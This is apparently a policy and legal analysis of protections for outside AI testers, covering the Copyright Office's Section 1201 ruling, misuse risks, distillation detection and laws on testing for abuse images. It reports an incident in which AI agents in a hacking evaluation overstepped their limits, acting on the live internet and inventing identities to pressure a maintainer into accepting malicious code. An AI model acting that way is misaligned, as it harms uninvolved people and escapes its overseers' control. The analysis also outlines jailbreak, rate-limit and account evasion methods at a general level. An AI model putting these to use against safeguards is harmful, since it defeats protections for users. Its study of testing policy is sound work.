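The request failed on causation. Under the statute, a digital lock "effectively controls access" if, in ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Bypassing the lock means avoiding or disabling it without that authority. The U.S. Copyright Office applied these definitions to each of the three controls that supporters had listed.

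A password system is a standard example of a digital lock, and a tester who hacked into one could well violate Section 1201. But the exemption's supporters described testers who open an account intending to break its terms, open another after a ban, or borrow a colleague's. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using valid login details, even without permission, is not circumvention. The person has used the lock as intended, though perhaps dishonestly. Perlmutter added that she was not endorsing this conduct, only finding that Section 1201 does not cover it.

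This part of her reasoning covers B's invented identities and any false age that C gives when registering, but it does not protect B or C under other laws. Opening a new account after a personal ban probably does not violate Section 1201, but under *Facebook v. Power Ventures* it could be a serious risk under the CFAA.

**Rate limits.** Perlmutter thought that rate limits did not control access in the statute's sense, because they require users to wait rather than to supply something, such as a password. She also doubted that testers were circumventing them. One technique in the record, called backoff, complies with the limit by making a program wait longer after each error message. OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.

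Another technique is to send queries from changing internet addresses. On this technique, she relied on a 2016 case in which a website blocked all traffic from certain cloud companies and internet providers. The defendants could still reach the site through other providers, so the court held that the block did not effectively control access.

The Register distinguished three kinds of guardrails for stopping a model from producing harmful output. A company can filter the model's inputs or outputs, possibly using a second language model to check whether a request breaks the rules. It can add hidden instructions to the user's prompt. Or it can train the model further to make harmful answers less likely.

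None of these requires a user to apply a key or anything like one. A nearly endless variety of prompts gets through, and the line between those and the blocked ones is blurred. In one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when no one tried to evade them. In another, of 200 requests, guardrails blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones.

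Even if guardrails were locks, Perlmutter did not think jailbreak prompts bypassed them. A person who hides a question about malware inside a role-play is still typing a prompt, and the system seems to process it like any other. Adding a string of apparently random characters to a request came closest to traditional hacking, but she was not convinced that this was different either. She took a similar view of fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own data. Research had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, which suggests that the training hardly functions as a lock.

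Perlmutter's argument is strong when the copyrighted work is the chatbot's software, because the guardrail doesn't block access to it. It is weaker against NTIA's example, where the work is the hidden system prompt, which the model is supposed to reveal to no one. She replied only that jailbreaking, as the record described it, was unlikely to be circumvention. She could also have argued that a model trained never to reveal its instructions isn't a lock in the statute's sense, because such a lock has an authorised way through. A court could still agree with NTIA. This matters for some bias tests, because a system prompt may contain the instruction that causes the bias.

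### The missing evidence of harm

Perlmutter also found no good evidence that Section 1201 had stopped anyone. The supporters relied on the jailbreaking study, which ran only a small experiment on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. The study also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. Perlmutter accepted that Baidu's controls had affected the research, but the researchers had not said they feared copyright law.

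She treated the Midjourney bans similarly. Reid Southen, the banned researcher, opened two more accounts and finished the project, and there was no sign that the company had threatened a claim under Section 1201. Longpre and colleagues had named Section 1201 as a legal risk, but she found that they gave no example of a project dropped because of it. She also quoted their warning that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. They had written this to argue for promises from companies, but it also supported her view that an exemption would not solve the problem.

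The U.S. Copyright Office did not insist on lawsuits or threatening letters, but Perlmutter thought the lack of any concrete example was telling when a claim under Section 1201 seemed unlikely to succeed anyway. It may seem unfair to demand examples of research that never happened, especially as some researchers may not want to tell a government office that they had considered breaking a company's terms.

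Another request from the same round shows how specific evidence could help. Public Knowledge and iFixit asked to bypass locks on commercial and industrial equipment to repair it. They gave examples from four areas, including soft-serve ice cream machines. Perlmutter rejected the broad class but recommended an exemption for food-preparation equipment in shops and restaurants, where she found enough proof of harm. The AI petition had no comparable evidence, such as a named researcher who had given up on studying a particular device they owned because they would have had to break its encryption.

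Another reason she refused was that an exemption might hurt testers by implying that anyone outside it was violating Section 1201. This concern is serious. If the Office had granted NTIA's version and a tester then failed its condition about avoiding harm, the company could argue that the tester had lost the exemption and broken the law, even though the test probably would not have violated Section 1201 in the first place.

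### Her answer to NTIA, and the referral to Congress

Perlmutter gave her view on each technique, as NTIA had asked. Her office and NTIA agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about jailbreaks.

She had "significant reservations" about dropping the access condition but did not have to decide the point. Earlier exemptions had covered works and devices that people had obtained or accessed lawfully, while this one would mainly have covered other companies' servers. She would have had to consider the risk of abuse, the cost of running a model for large numbers of test queries, and whether companies might respond by cutting back free services. These concerns are real, but they seem a better reason to limit the number of queries than to refuse all protection.

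She also declined to reinterpret the security exemption. Nobody had requested this in the way the process requires, and it was unclear whether the evidence would support it. A broader interpretation would do little for testers of hosted chatbots, because they would still need the operator's authorisation.

She concluded that the solution lay outside copyright law because the main obstacle was the companies' control of their platforms. She said that other government agencies, which she did not name, might have the authority to help, and that this was an area "where Congress may wish to act". That is weaker than the Office's recommendation, in the same document, to legislate on access to works for people with disabilities. She also invited the supporters to return in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was causing their difficulties.

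The Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

### What the denial settles

The refusal was not a judgment that bias testers deserve less protection than security researchers. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, told reporters that it was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", IPWatchdog reported. A company would therefore be wrong to cite the refusal as official disapproval of outside testing.

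The Register's reasoning may be nearly as useful to people who test hosted chatbots as the exemption would have been. On her analysis, A, B and C probably did not violate Section 1201 by opening extra accounts, pacing their queries or wording a prompt cleverly. But her reasoning lacks the force of law that an exemption would have had, and she limited many of her findings to "this record". Courts may find her reading persuasive, but since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* they have to decide for themselves what a federal statute means.

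The denial is less helpful to people who bypass actual access controls. Someone who breaks the encryption on a talking toy to test its chatbot for harmful advice probably falls outside the security exemption, and Perlmutter excluded such devices from the class she assessed. An exemption would most help this kind of tester, who owns the device and might have no account for a company to close, but its supporters built their case on hosted chatbots, where it would help least.

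The question is also unresolved for AI that does not generate content. If B's hiring tool only produces scores, it falls outside the class Perlmutter considered. Her reasoning about accounts and rate limits should still apply, because it does not depend on what the software produces.

### The 2026–27 proceeding

The supporters' next opportunity came in June 2026, when the U.S. Copyright Office opened its tenth round and set an August 24 deadline for petitions for new exemptions. In its October 28 notice, the Office sorted the proposals into ten classes and put the contested renewal for medical device repair into a broader class on repair. The planned renewal of the security research exemption keeps its existing wording, so it will not bring the wider reading that NTIA wanted.

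It is unclear whether any of the ten classes covers AI testing. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, counts 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and names six of the classes. Two concern video games, and the others concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions and repair. Neither Gayed nor the Office's summary page names the remaining four, so these sources do not show whether the supporters have tried again or given up.

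The notice discusses AI in connection with a different exemption, for researchers who analyse large collections of texts or films. Gayed quotes the Office as agreeing that this exemption permits bypassing locks to compile training data for AI models. It applies to academic researchers at nonprofit institutions and concerns training data, so it would not protect someone who tests a model's outputs.

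If one of the remaining classes covers AI testing, its supporters must submit their legal arguments and evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents then have until February 22, 2027, replies are due on March 22, and hearings follow in the spring. Any new exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030. If none of the classes covers AI testing, supporters will have to wait for the next round, for exemptions starting in October 2030, because the deadline for new petitions has passed.

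## Whether a safe harbour would shelter misuse

The argument for extending protection also needs the cost in misuse to be acceptable. Critics have good reasons to doubt that it would be. Their objection combines four claims:

1. Bad actors could call themselves researchers.
2. A test can produce something dangerous, whatever the tester intended.
3. A jailbreak published for one model may work on others, and there may be no quick fix.
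4. A company that has to tolerate probing loses one of its ways of spotting abuse.

Someone who wants help building a weapon and someone testing whether a chatbot gives such help may type the same words, and the answer is equally useful to both. A company that had promised not to act against testers would have to tell the two apart from a few lines of text. If it mistook the first for a tester, that person would have the instructions and might also publish the method for getting them.

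The objection is strong for tests of that kind, but much weaker for what Testers B and C do.

### How dangerous each kind of test is

B's test produces several thousand scores, and it is hard to see how anyone could use them to hurt people. A job applicant might respond to the results by using a different name on a CV. Bias testing rarely needs a jailbreak, so B has no method to publish that would help an attacker.

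C's test carries some risk, because a suicide plan written for an imaginary 15-year-old could harm a real teenager who read it. C should therefore not publish the plan in full. But C's prompts resemble what a distressed teenager might type anyway, and publishing them reveals no technique.

Tests for help with weapons or hacking are different because the output itself is dangerous, even if the tester never publishes it. The danger also grows as the evidence becomes more convincing. A chatbot's first compliant answer shows only that it failed to refuse, because the instructions may be useless. To show that the chatbot can really help, the tester needs complete, correct instructions or an attack that works. B's evidence also becomes more convincing as B collects more scores, but 7,100 scores are no more dangerous than 200.

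| Claim | Hiring bias (Tester B) | Self-harm advice (Tester C) | Help with weapons or hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | Little to gain, except as cover for copying a model | Little to gain | A lot to gain |
| Dangerous output | Almost none | Some, if published in full | High, even if unpublished |
| Jailbreaks that spread | Rarely needs one | Often needs none | Often depends on one |
| Harder to spot abuse | Yes, because mass queries can look like copying | Somewhat: staff might mistake a real child for a tester | Yes, because testers and attackers send similar prompts |

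The worry that jailbreaks will spread applies mainly to models that companies host themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has pointed out that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A published jailbreak therefore adds little to what people can already do with downloaded models.

On hosted models, companies can at least make known methods less effective. OpenAI checks its GPT-6 Astra model against jailbreaks that testers found earlier. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks that sought hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, so an attacker who keeps trying may succeed.

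Longpre and colleagues would have testers keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, after reporting it to the company. If the company has no fix by then, the delay has only postponed the danger.

### How the stakes rose in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

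AISI reported a further advance on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way to break in. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Before Mythos Preview in April, no model had completed even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

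Members of the public could not simply repeat this. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, according to the abstract of its paper *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The simulated network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

But this means that an ordinary customer's access to such abilities depends heavily on the safeguards, which harmful-output testers try to get past. It is now more valuable for an honest tester to find a weakness first, but also more harmful if a tester is lying or careless with the result.

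The 2026 results hardly affect the case for B, because having GPT-6.2 Astra rank fictitious job applications is as harmless as having a 2023 model rank them.

### Should one rule cover all "harmful output"?

Longpre and colleagues define the protected research by what a company's usage policy forbids, so their proposal would cover research that elicits a slur, a suicide plan or working attack code on broadly the same terms. That was easier to defend when they published it in March 2024 than it is now.

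There is still a good argument for a single rule. Longpre et al. concluded from informal discussions with colleagues that researchers who fear penalties have an incentive to study less important risks. They might choose a milder attack over a more dangerous one, or study text instead of images and tool use. A law that protected only harmless tests would strengthen this incentive, and the most dangerous abilities might then get the least outside scrutiny. Testers also can't always predict what a prompt will produce, so they could accidentally cross from a protected category into an unprotected one.

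However, invited evaluators can do much of the dangerous testing. AISI could test the OpenAI models with their safeguards off because it had an arrangement with the company, and no safe harbour would give outside testers that access. Invited evaluators focus much less on hiring bias, so outside testers matter more there.

The best compromise is probably to protect testers who prompt a model for harmful output in most cases, but to limit what they may do with the output depending on what it contains. Longpre and colleagues already suggest this for personal data. A tester who comes across it would have to stop, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy. The same limit would suit instructions for a weapon, because the company needs to know that its model gives them and hardly anyone else needs the text. However, outsiders could not check a claim after the tester had deleted the evidence.

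That limit would be absurd for B, because B has to keep every score so that others can check the calculation. C needs to keep at least a redacted transcript. One set of conditions for all "harmful output" would therefore be too loose for weapons tests or too strict for most other tests. Images that are illegal to possess also need separate treatment, because even a tester who deletes them may already have committed a crime.

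### Have impostors used research as a cover?

People seeking to misuse AI have used research programmes to get accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic wrote that fraudulent accounts were most commonly set up through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and that it had tightened its checks on all three. It gave no figures for each route, so research programmes may account for only a small part of the fraud.

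These are also access programmes, and an impostor can use access straight away. A legal safe harbour helps an impostor only if someone sues or prosecutes, and by then a court can look at what the person did.

The best-known case of extortion presented as security research involved Uber. In 2016 two hackers downloaded data on about 57 million riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewarded people for reporting flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Both men later pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit extortion. A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld Sullivan's conviction and rejected the argument that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact.

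This case partly supports the critics, because calling the crime research helped to hide it for about a year. But the company was as responsible for that as the hackers were, and the label did not protect the hackers or Sullivan in court.

In June 2024 the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken said that security researchers had used a flaw to withdraw nearly $3 million and were refusing to return it until Kraken estimated how much damage the flaw could have done. Kraken called this extortion. The security firm CertiK then identified itself as the tester, defended its work as legitimate and accused Kraken of threatening its employees. CertiK returned the money within days. A rule that protected "good faith" would not have quickly settled the dispute, since both sides claimed to be acting in good faith.

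Neither case depended on the copyright exemption or the 2022 charging policy, and two cases can't show how often people abuse such protections. Even with a thorough search, the rate would be hard to measure, because prosecutors rarely announce the cases they decline and a company that accepts someone's claim to have been doing research has little reason to publicise it. The evidence is therefore too limited to show whether abuse is common or negligible.

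### Telling a bias test from distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also use distillation to copy abilities that someone else spent heavily to develop. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying American models this way. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes millions of requests since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms.

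Distillation is the hardest case for a safe harbour that covers bias testing, because a distiller and B both send a large number of similar queries from many accounts and record the answers. The problem is clearest if B sends the applications directly to a general model, such as the one a hiring tool runs on, since a competitor is more likely to want to copy the general model than the hiring tool.

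B's test is much smaller than the reported campaigns. The table uses Anthropic's figures for three of them and an example from Google that Lawfare reported.

| Activity | Queries | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Tester B | 7,100 | 1 |
| Google's example | 100,000 | 14 times |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 21 times |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 480 times |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 1,800 times |

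A company could therefore treat anything below, say, 20,000 queries as unlikely to be serious distillation, but larger bias studies would exceed that. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used 24,024 pairs of candidates. If the researchers submitted each candidate to a model once, that would take about 48,000 queries, nearly half the number in Google's example.

The company also sees the total only after it has worked out which accounts belong together. The three campaigns Anthropic described used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. If B divided 7,100 applications among 11 accounts, each would send about 645, so one of B's accounts would look nearly the same as one of the distillers'.

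The other signs of distillation that Anthropic lists are repetitive prompts, a narrow focus and content that is valuable for training a model. B's applications are repetitive and narrow. They seem less valuable for training, since distillers mostly wanted coding, reasoning and tool use. But DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and scoring a job application is a similar task. If B asked the model to explain each score to find out where the bias came from, the test would look even more like an attempt to collect the model's reasoning.

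Paying for an account doesn't distinguish researchers from people misusing AI. At the U.S. Copyright Office's hearing, Longpre said that the suspended researchers he had spoken to were paying for their accounts. US agencies say Chinese companies also paid, buying premium subscriptions in bulk.

Matched pairs are probably the most useful way to tell bias testing from distillation. If B sends matched pairs, the two applications in each pair differ only in the name. Distillers generally want variety, because a second answer to nearly the same question adds little to training. A company that looked for matched pairs could therefore recognise many bias tests. But a distiller could add some pairs as camouflage, and Anthropic found one network that mixed distillation with unrelated customer requests to make it harder to detect.

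The agencies advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, which might describe B's. They also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. If the company mistakes B for a distiller and alters the responses, B may publish false results without knowing it. This would be worse for B than a suspension, which would at least show B that the test had stopped.

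Even random alterations to a model's answers could distort a bias test. Suppose a model recommends call-backs for 30% of men and 27% of women, and the company replaces one answer in five with a coin toss. The rates become 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34% for men and 0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 50% = 31.6% for women. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, and B's chance of detecting it with 7,100 applications falls from 80% to about 58%. If the company altered the answers for only some accounts, and B had put most of the women's applications in one group of accounts, the results could also show a bias that the model doesn't have.

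B could avoid most of this by telling the company about the test in advance. Morgan Reed, the president of ACT, the app developers' association, suggested at the hearing that better communication might solve the problem faster than government could. Longpre answered that companies lacked the staff to deal with thousands of researchers, and that an email from his own lab about a planned study had gone unanswered. A company that knew which account was B's could also treat it differently from other accounts, which would defeat the purpose of testing from outside.

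### Where the replies to the objection fail

Supporters often reply that a safe harbour removes liability but leaves every safeguard in place. Reed told the hearing that an unannounced tester is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker" and that it would be a failure of duty not to put up every possible barrier. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council agreed that companies could keep blocking such testers. The exemption he wanted would only have prevented a copyright claim afterwards. Reed accepted this as a clarification, though he still doubted that the U.S. Copyright Office was the right place to ask for an exemption.

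This answer works well for a purely legal safe harbour, but not for a technical one, which is a company's promise not to suspend or block the accounts of good-faith testers. B and C need this protection most. Longpre and colleagues admit that it is difficult to tell researchers from malicious users without notable costs to the company, although they think this difficulty can be overcome.

OpenAI's treatment of suspicious accounts illustrates the difficulty. If it considers an account high-risk, its model refuses a wider range of hacking requests from that account, and its monitoring covers more context. If OpenAI exempted testers on their word alone, anyone could escape these measures by claiming to be a tester. But if it exempts nobody, a tester with a flagged account will be testing a stricter model than the public uses, and may report that the model is safer than it is.

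Another reply is that terms of service don't deter criminals. The distillation campaigns support this, since one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones Anthropic banned. Criminals can also use downloaded models, which no company can monitor.

But companies also use their terms as grounds for closing accounts, and abusers lose some time and money with each closure. Some people who misuse a chatbot are impulsive, and a warning may be enough to stop them. Downloaded models are also not a full substitute for closed ones. AISI treats the gap between the hacking abilities of closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. If closed models became easier to misuse, defenders would have less of that time.

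The strongest reply is that testers who act in bad faith would lose protection. Longpre and colleagues, following an earlier proposal for research on social media, propose judging testers afterwards by their conduct. Someone who extracted instructions for a weapon, kept them and told nobody would be as exposed to a lawsuit as without the safe harbour.

Judging conduct afterwards works well against people a court can reach. It does much less against an anonymous user abroad, and anyone who has obtained the instructions still knows them after losing legal protection. It is probably enough for B's kind of test, where a false claim of good faith uses up some of the company's computing time, but it may come too late for weapons tests and some hacking tests.

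Good faith also doesn't guarantee that a test is harmless. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine hacking evaluation in July 2026 that reached real people. AISI had run the test 122 times across seven models, and in 10 runs AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

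An ordinary outside tester could not have arranged this test, because AISI had special permission to turn off the models' misuse filters, so the test is weak evidence about what B or C might do. But outside testers can also give an agent internet access, and the people it contacts will not have agreed to take part. Much of the activity in AISI's test happened on GitHub, which confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms. A promise from Anthropic or OpenAI not to sue would not have bound GitHub.

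The existing protections for security research require a test "designed to avoid any harm". A private tester who had set up the same evaluation as AISI might struggle to meet that condition, because AISI deliberately left internet access open, did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring built to stop them during the test.

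## Tests that may produce illegal content

In the United States, possessing a chatbot's instructions for hacking a network or building a weapon is rarely a crime. But someone who tests whether an image model will make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may commit a serious crime if it does, whatever they meant to do with the result. A safe harbour for this testing would have to change criminal law, because a company's promise not to sue would not prevent prosecution.

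### Why US law leaves little room for research

Federal child-pornography law punishes anyone who knowingly receives, distributes or possesses sexual images of a real child. It also covers images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that look just like photographs of a real child. A separate obscenity law, Section 1466A, covers making an obscene image of a child who does not exist. A first offence of possession usually carries up to ten years in prison, and receiving an image carries five to 20 years.

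These offences depend on what a person knowingly did, regardless of motive. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a journalist who had exchanged child abuse images online and said he was researching a story. The court held that the First Amendment gave him no defence. The images showed real children, but a researcher who relied on good motives would face much the same problem.

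The Constitution limits what Congress can ban when no real child is involved. The Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on "virtual" child pornography in 2002. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that Section 1466A is narrower because it requires the image to be legally obscene. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, concluded that some AI-generated abuse images are protected speech and some are not. A tester can't know which kind a model will produce, and the image might resemble a real child, perhaps one whose photographs were in the training data.

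In October 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-generated child abuse images that depict no real person and never leave the home, according to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026). Judge John Lee, who wrote the ruling, invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it.

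The ruling offers testers little protection because it concerns possession, and the trial court had allowed a charge of producing obscene images to proceed. A company's laboratory is also not a home, and a hosted model sends its images over the internet. A private individual who keeps such images at home may therefore have a stronger constitutional argument than an engineer who generates one to test a filter.

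Federal law has a narrow defence for people charged with possession. They must have had fewer than three images, shown them to nobody except the police, and promptly destroyed or reported them. This suits someone who comes across an image by accident, including a tester who was looking for something else, but it doesn't suit a systematic test.

Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its model makes an illegal image in response to fewer than one in 1,000 hostile prompts. It would need to run about 3,000 prompts without a failure, because a model that fails at a rate of one in 1,000 has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing them all. Such a model would produce three illegal images on average over those 3,000 prompts, and the chance of at least three would be about 58%. The defence covers at most two images and does not apply to a charge of making them.

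Congress has also shielded online companies that handle abuse images in order to report them, but that protection doesn't cover a company that generates new ones as a test.

### What companies and outside testers do instead

In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn told Mithani (2025) that companies that want to test their models are working with "one hand tied behind their backs", while people who misuse the models accept no such limit. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, from the industry alliance Tech Coalition, advises companies to copy how bad actors misuse systems "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries", but companies often can't do both when testing for abuse images.

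The main alternative to generating illegal content is to infer from legal tests whether a model could produce it. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model can make sexual images of children if it can make images of children and images of nude adults. Thorn's reasoning is that a model can combine concepts it has learned separately.

This is a reasonable warning sign, but it can't show whether a product is safe. A hosted service may have filters that block the combination, and a tester who looks only at the permitted parts learns nothing about how well those filters work. Removing one part from the training data may not prevent the combination. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from an experiment in which her team automatically filtered out about 94% of a model's training data for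 one concept, such as images of children. The model could still combine that concept with another, producing a picture of a child wearing glasses.

Some companies rely on partners whom the authorities allow to store and review abuse images. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said its team has to wait for feedback from such partners when a model performs badly, which slows the work. Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

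Few AI companies discuss this testing publicly, so their practices are hard to know. Meta, Microsoft and CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, committed in 2024 to principles that include red teaming for AI-generated abuse images. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but it doesn't explain how in its published account.

Outside testers are worse off than companies because they are end users. State laws on AI-generated abuse images apply to the end user who creates or shares an image, not to the company that supplied the tool, according to Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025). Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, predicted that platforms would report all such images, including those that are protected speech. An outside tester who produces such an image could therefore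 lose an account and have to explain the image to the police.

### Britain's plan to authorise testers

Britain had a similar problem. English law has long allowed a defence of "legitimate reason" for possessing an indecent photograph of a child. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the court accepted that academic research could qualify but told judges to treat such claims with scepticism. The defence does not cover making an image, so it does not protect a tester who causes a model to generate one.

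On November 12, 2025, the government announced amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular testers. In a letter to Lord Davies about the amendments (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for abuse images. The technology department's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (DSIT, 2025), said that the authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed.

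Parliament passed the bill in April 2026. Section 111 allows a secretary of state to make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to listed offences. The list covers child abuse images, extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and written guidance on abusing children. It also covers possession of an AI model adapted to make child abuse images, which the Act makes an offence with a maximum sentence of five years.

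Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it only lets ministers create the defence through regulations. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must approve those regulations first. Ministers appear not to have made any by early December 2026. If so, no tester has the defence yet, and neither the IWF nor any AI company has an authorisation under it.

The detailed terms are also unsettled, though the Act outlines them. Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the minister may also authorise civil servants, and Parliament gets no vote on individual authorisations. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records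 that Hanson promised the House of Lords rigorous conditions and oversight.

An authorisation would give a tester a defence only to the listed crimes, which do not include Britain's computer-hacking offences. A company could still close the tester's account or sue for breach of its terms. A British tester who prompts a model on American servers may also cause the image to be made in the United States, where a British minister's permission is no defence.

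### Proposals in the United States

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow law that lets AI companies test for abuse images without fear of prosecution. As a second choice, the Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it did for security researchers in 2022. An executive order might have the same effect, but a later administration could withdraw the letter or the order. Companies could also make private agreements with the Department, but Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for more than a few.

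She made the argument again in *The New York Times* in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent. She asked Congress for immediate hearings, Newser reported.

No federal defence for such tests seems to have followed. The closest bill to make progress would protect approved cloud companies that store abuse images under contract for police and prosecutors, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) reports that the Senate passed the bill on May 20, 2026, and that it reached the House the next day. The bill would not protect anyone who tests a model, but the Senate vote suggests that senators will accept an exception for named organisations with a defined job. A separate bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim appears to deal with abuse images in training data rather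 than with testing what a model produces, judging by Senator Cornyn's summary.

Some states have gone further. Arkansas's law on possessing abuse images has an exception for adversarial testing, Mithani reports, but a state can't protect testers from the stricter federal law. The same limit applies to OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, which asks states for both a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor" and clearer liability for attempts. Clearer liability would make the safe harbor more necessary, because a tester may then be at risk even when the model refuses.

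### Objections to a testing defence

Child-protection groups have mostly complained that the British plan is too weak. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed it but wants testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The charity has a good point, because a defence helps companies that already want to test but does not make careless ones apply. The 2026 Act gives ministers a separate power to impose duties on AI services over illegal content. They must report to Parliament on their progress by the end of 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before it.

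The same doubt has come up in the United States. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a technology blog post, agreed with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubted that xAI wanted a safer model. Pfefferkorn has also met resistance in Congress from people who think a safe harbour would help big technology companies that deserve punishment. But the current law gives companies an excuse for not testing, and a defence would remove it.

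A more serious worry is that offenders would pose as testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but also every outside tester the company had not chosen. The British scheme is better in this respect, because ministers could authorise a charity that the company would not have hired.

Civil-liberties objections concern the offences as well as the defence. Free-speech advocates have long argued that the state should not punish people for images that involve no real child, and the 2002 Supreme Court decision largely accepted this. On that view, Congress should narrow the crime instead of making exceptions to it. Narrowing it would not help testers much, because they can't guarantee that no real child's likeness will appear.

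Because ministers choose the testers, they could also leave out an organisation that had embarrassed the government, or set fees that a small charity can't pay. A committee of the Scottish Parliament sent questions about the new power to the Scottish and UK governments while the bill was in progress. The UK government argues in its memorandum that ministers need to act quickly as the technology and the list of suitable testers change. That justifies leaving the details to ministers, but publishing the list of testers and the reasons for each refusal would take little work and make favouritism easier to spot.

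### Licensing testers or judging them afterwards

The British plan licenses people before they test. Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy for security researchers, prosecutors decide afterwards whether what someone did was good-faith research.

| | Licence in advance | Judgement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who can test | Only those the authority has approved | Anyone who meets the conditions |
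| When testers know they are protected | Before they start, if they keep to the terms | Possibly not until a prosecutor or court decides |
| How it deals with impostors | Checks them before they have the material | Removes their protection after they have it |
| Who might lose out | Critics, newcomers and people without money | Cautious people who can't risk being wrong |

For abuse images, licensing testers in advance is clearly better than relying on a legal defence that courts judge afterwards. An impostor who obtains an image has already done the harm by the time a court rejects the defence, and an honest tester facing years in prison won't want to depend on how a court later views their motives. Licensing is also more practical because a few dozen competent organisations could probably test the main image models.

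A licence would be a bad way to protect Tester B, who sends invented job applications to a hiring tool. B's results are harmless, so checking B in advance prevents very little. An official who chose the testers could also decide which kinds of bias anyone looks for. Tester C, who poses as a distressed teenager, doesn't need a licence either, because possessing a chatbot's bad advice about self-harm is not a crime. Both would be better off with rules for judging their conduct afterwards.

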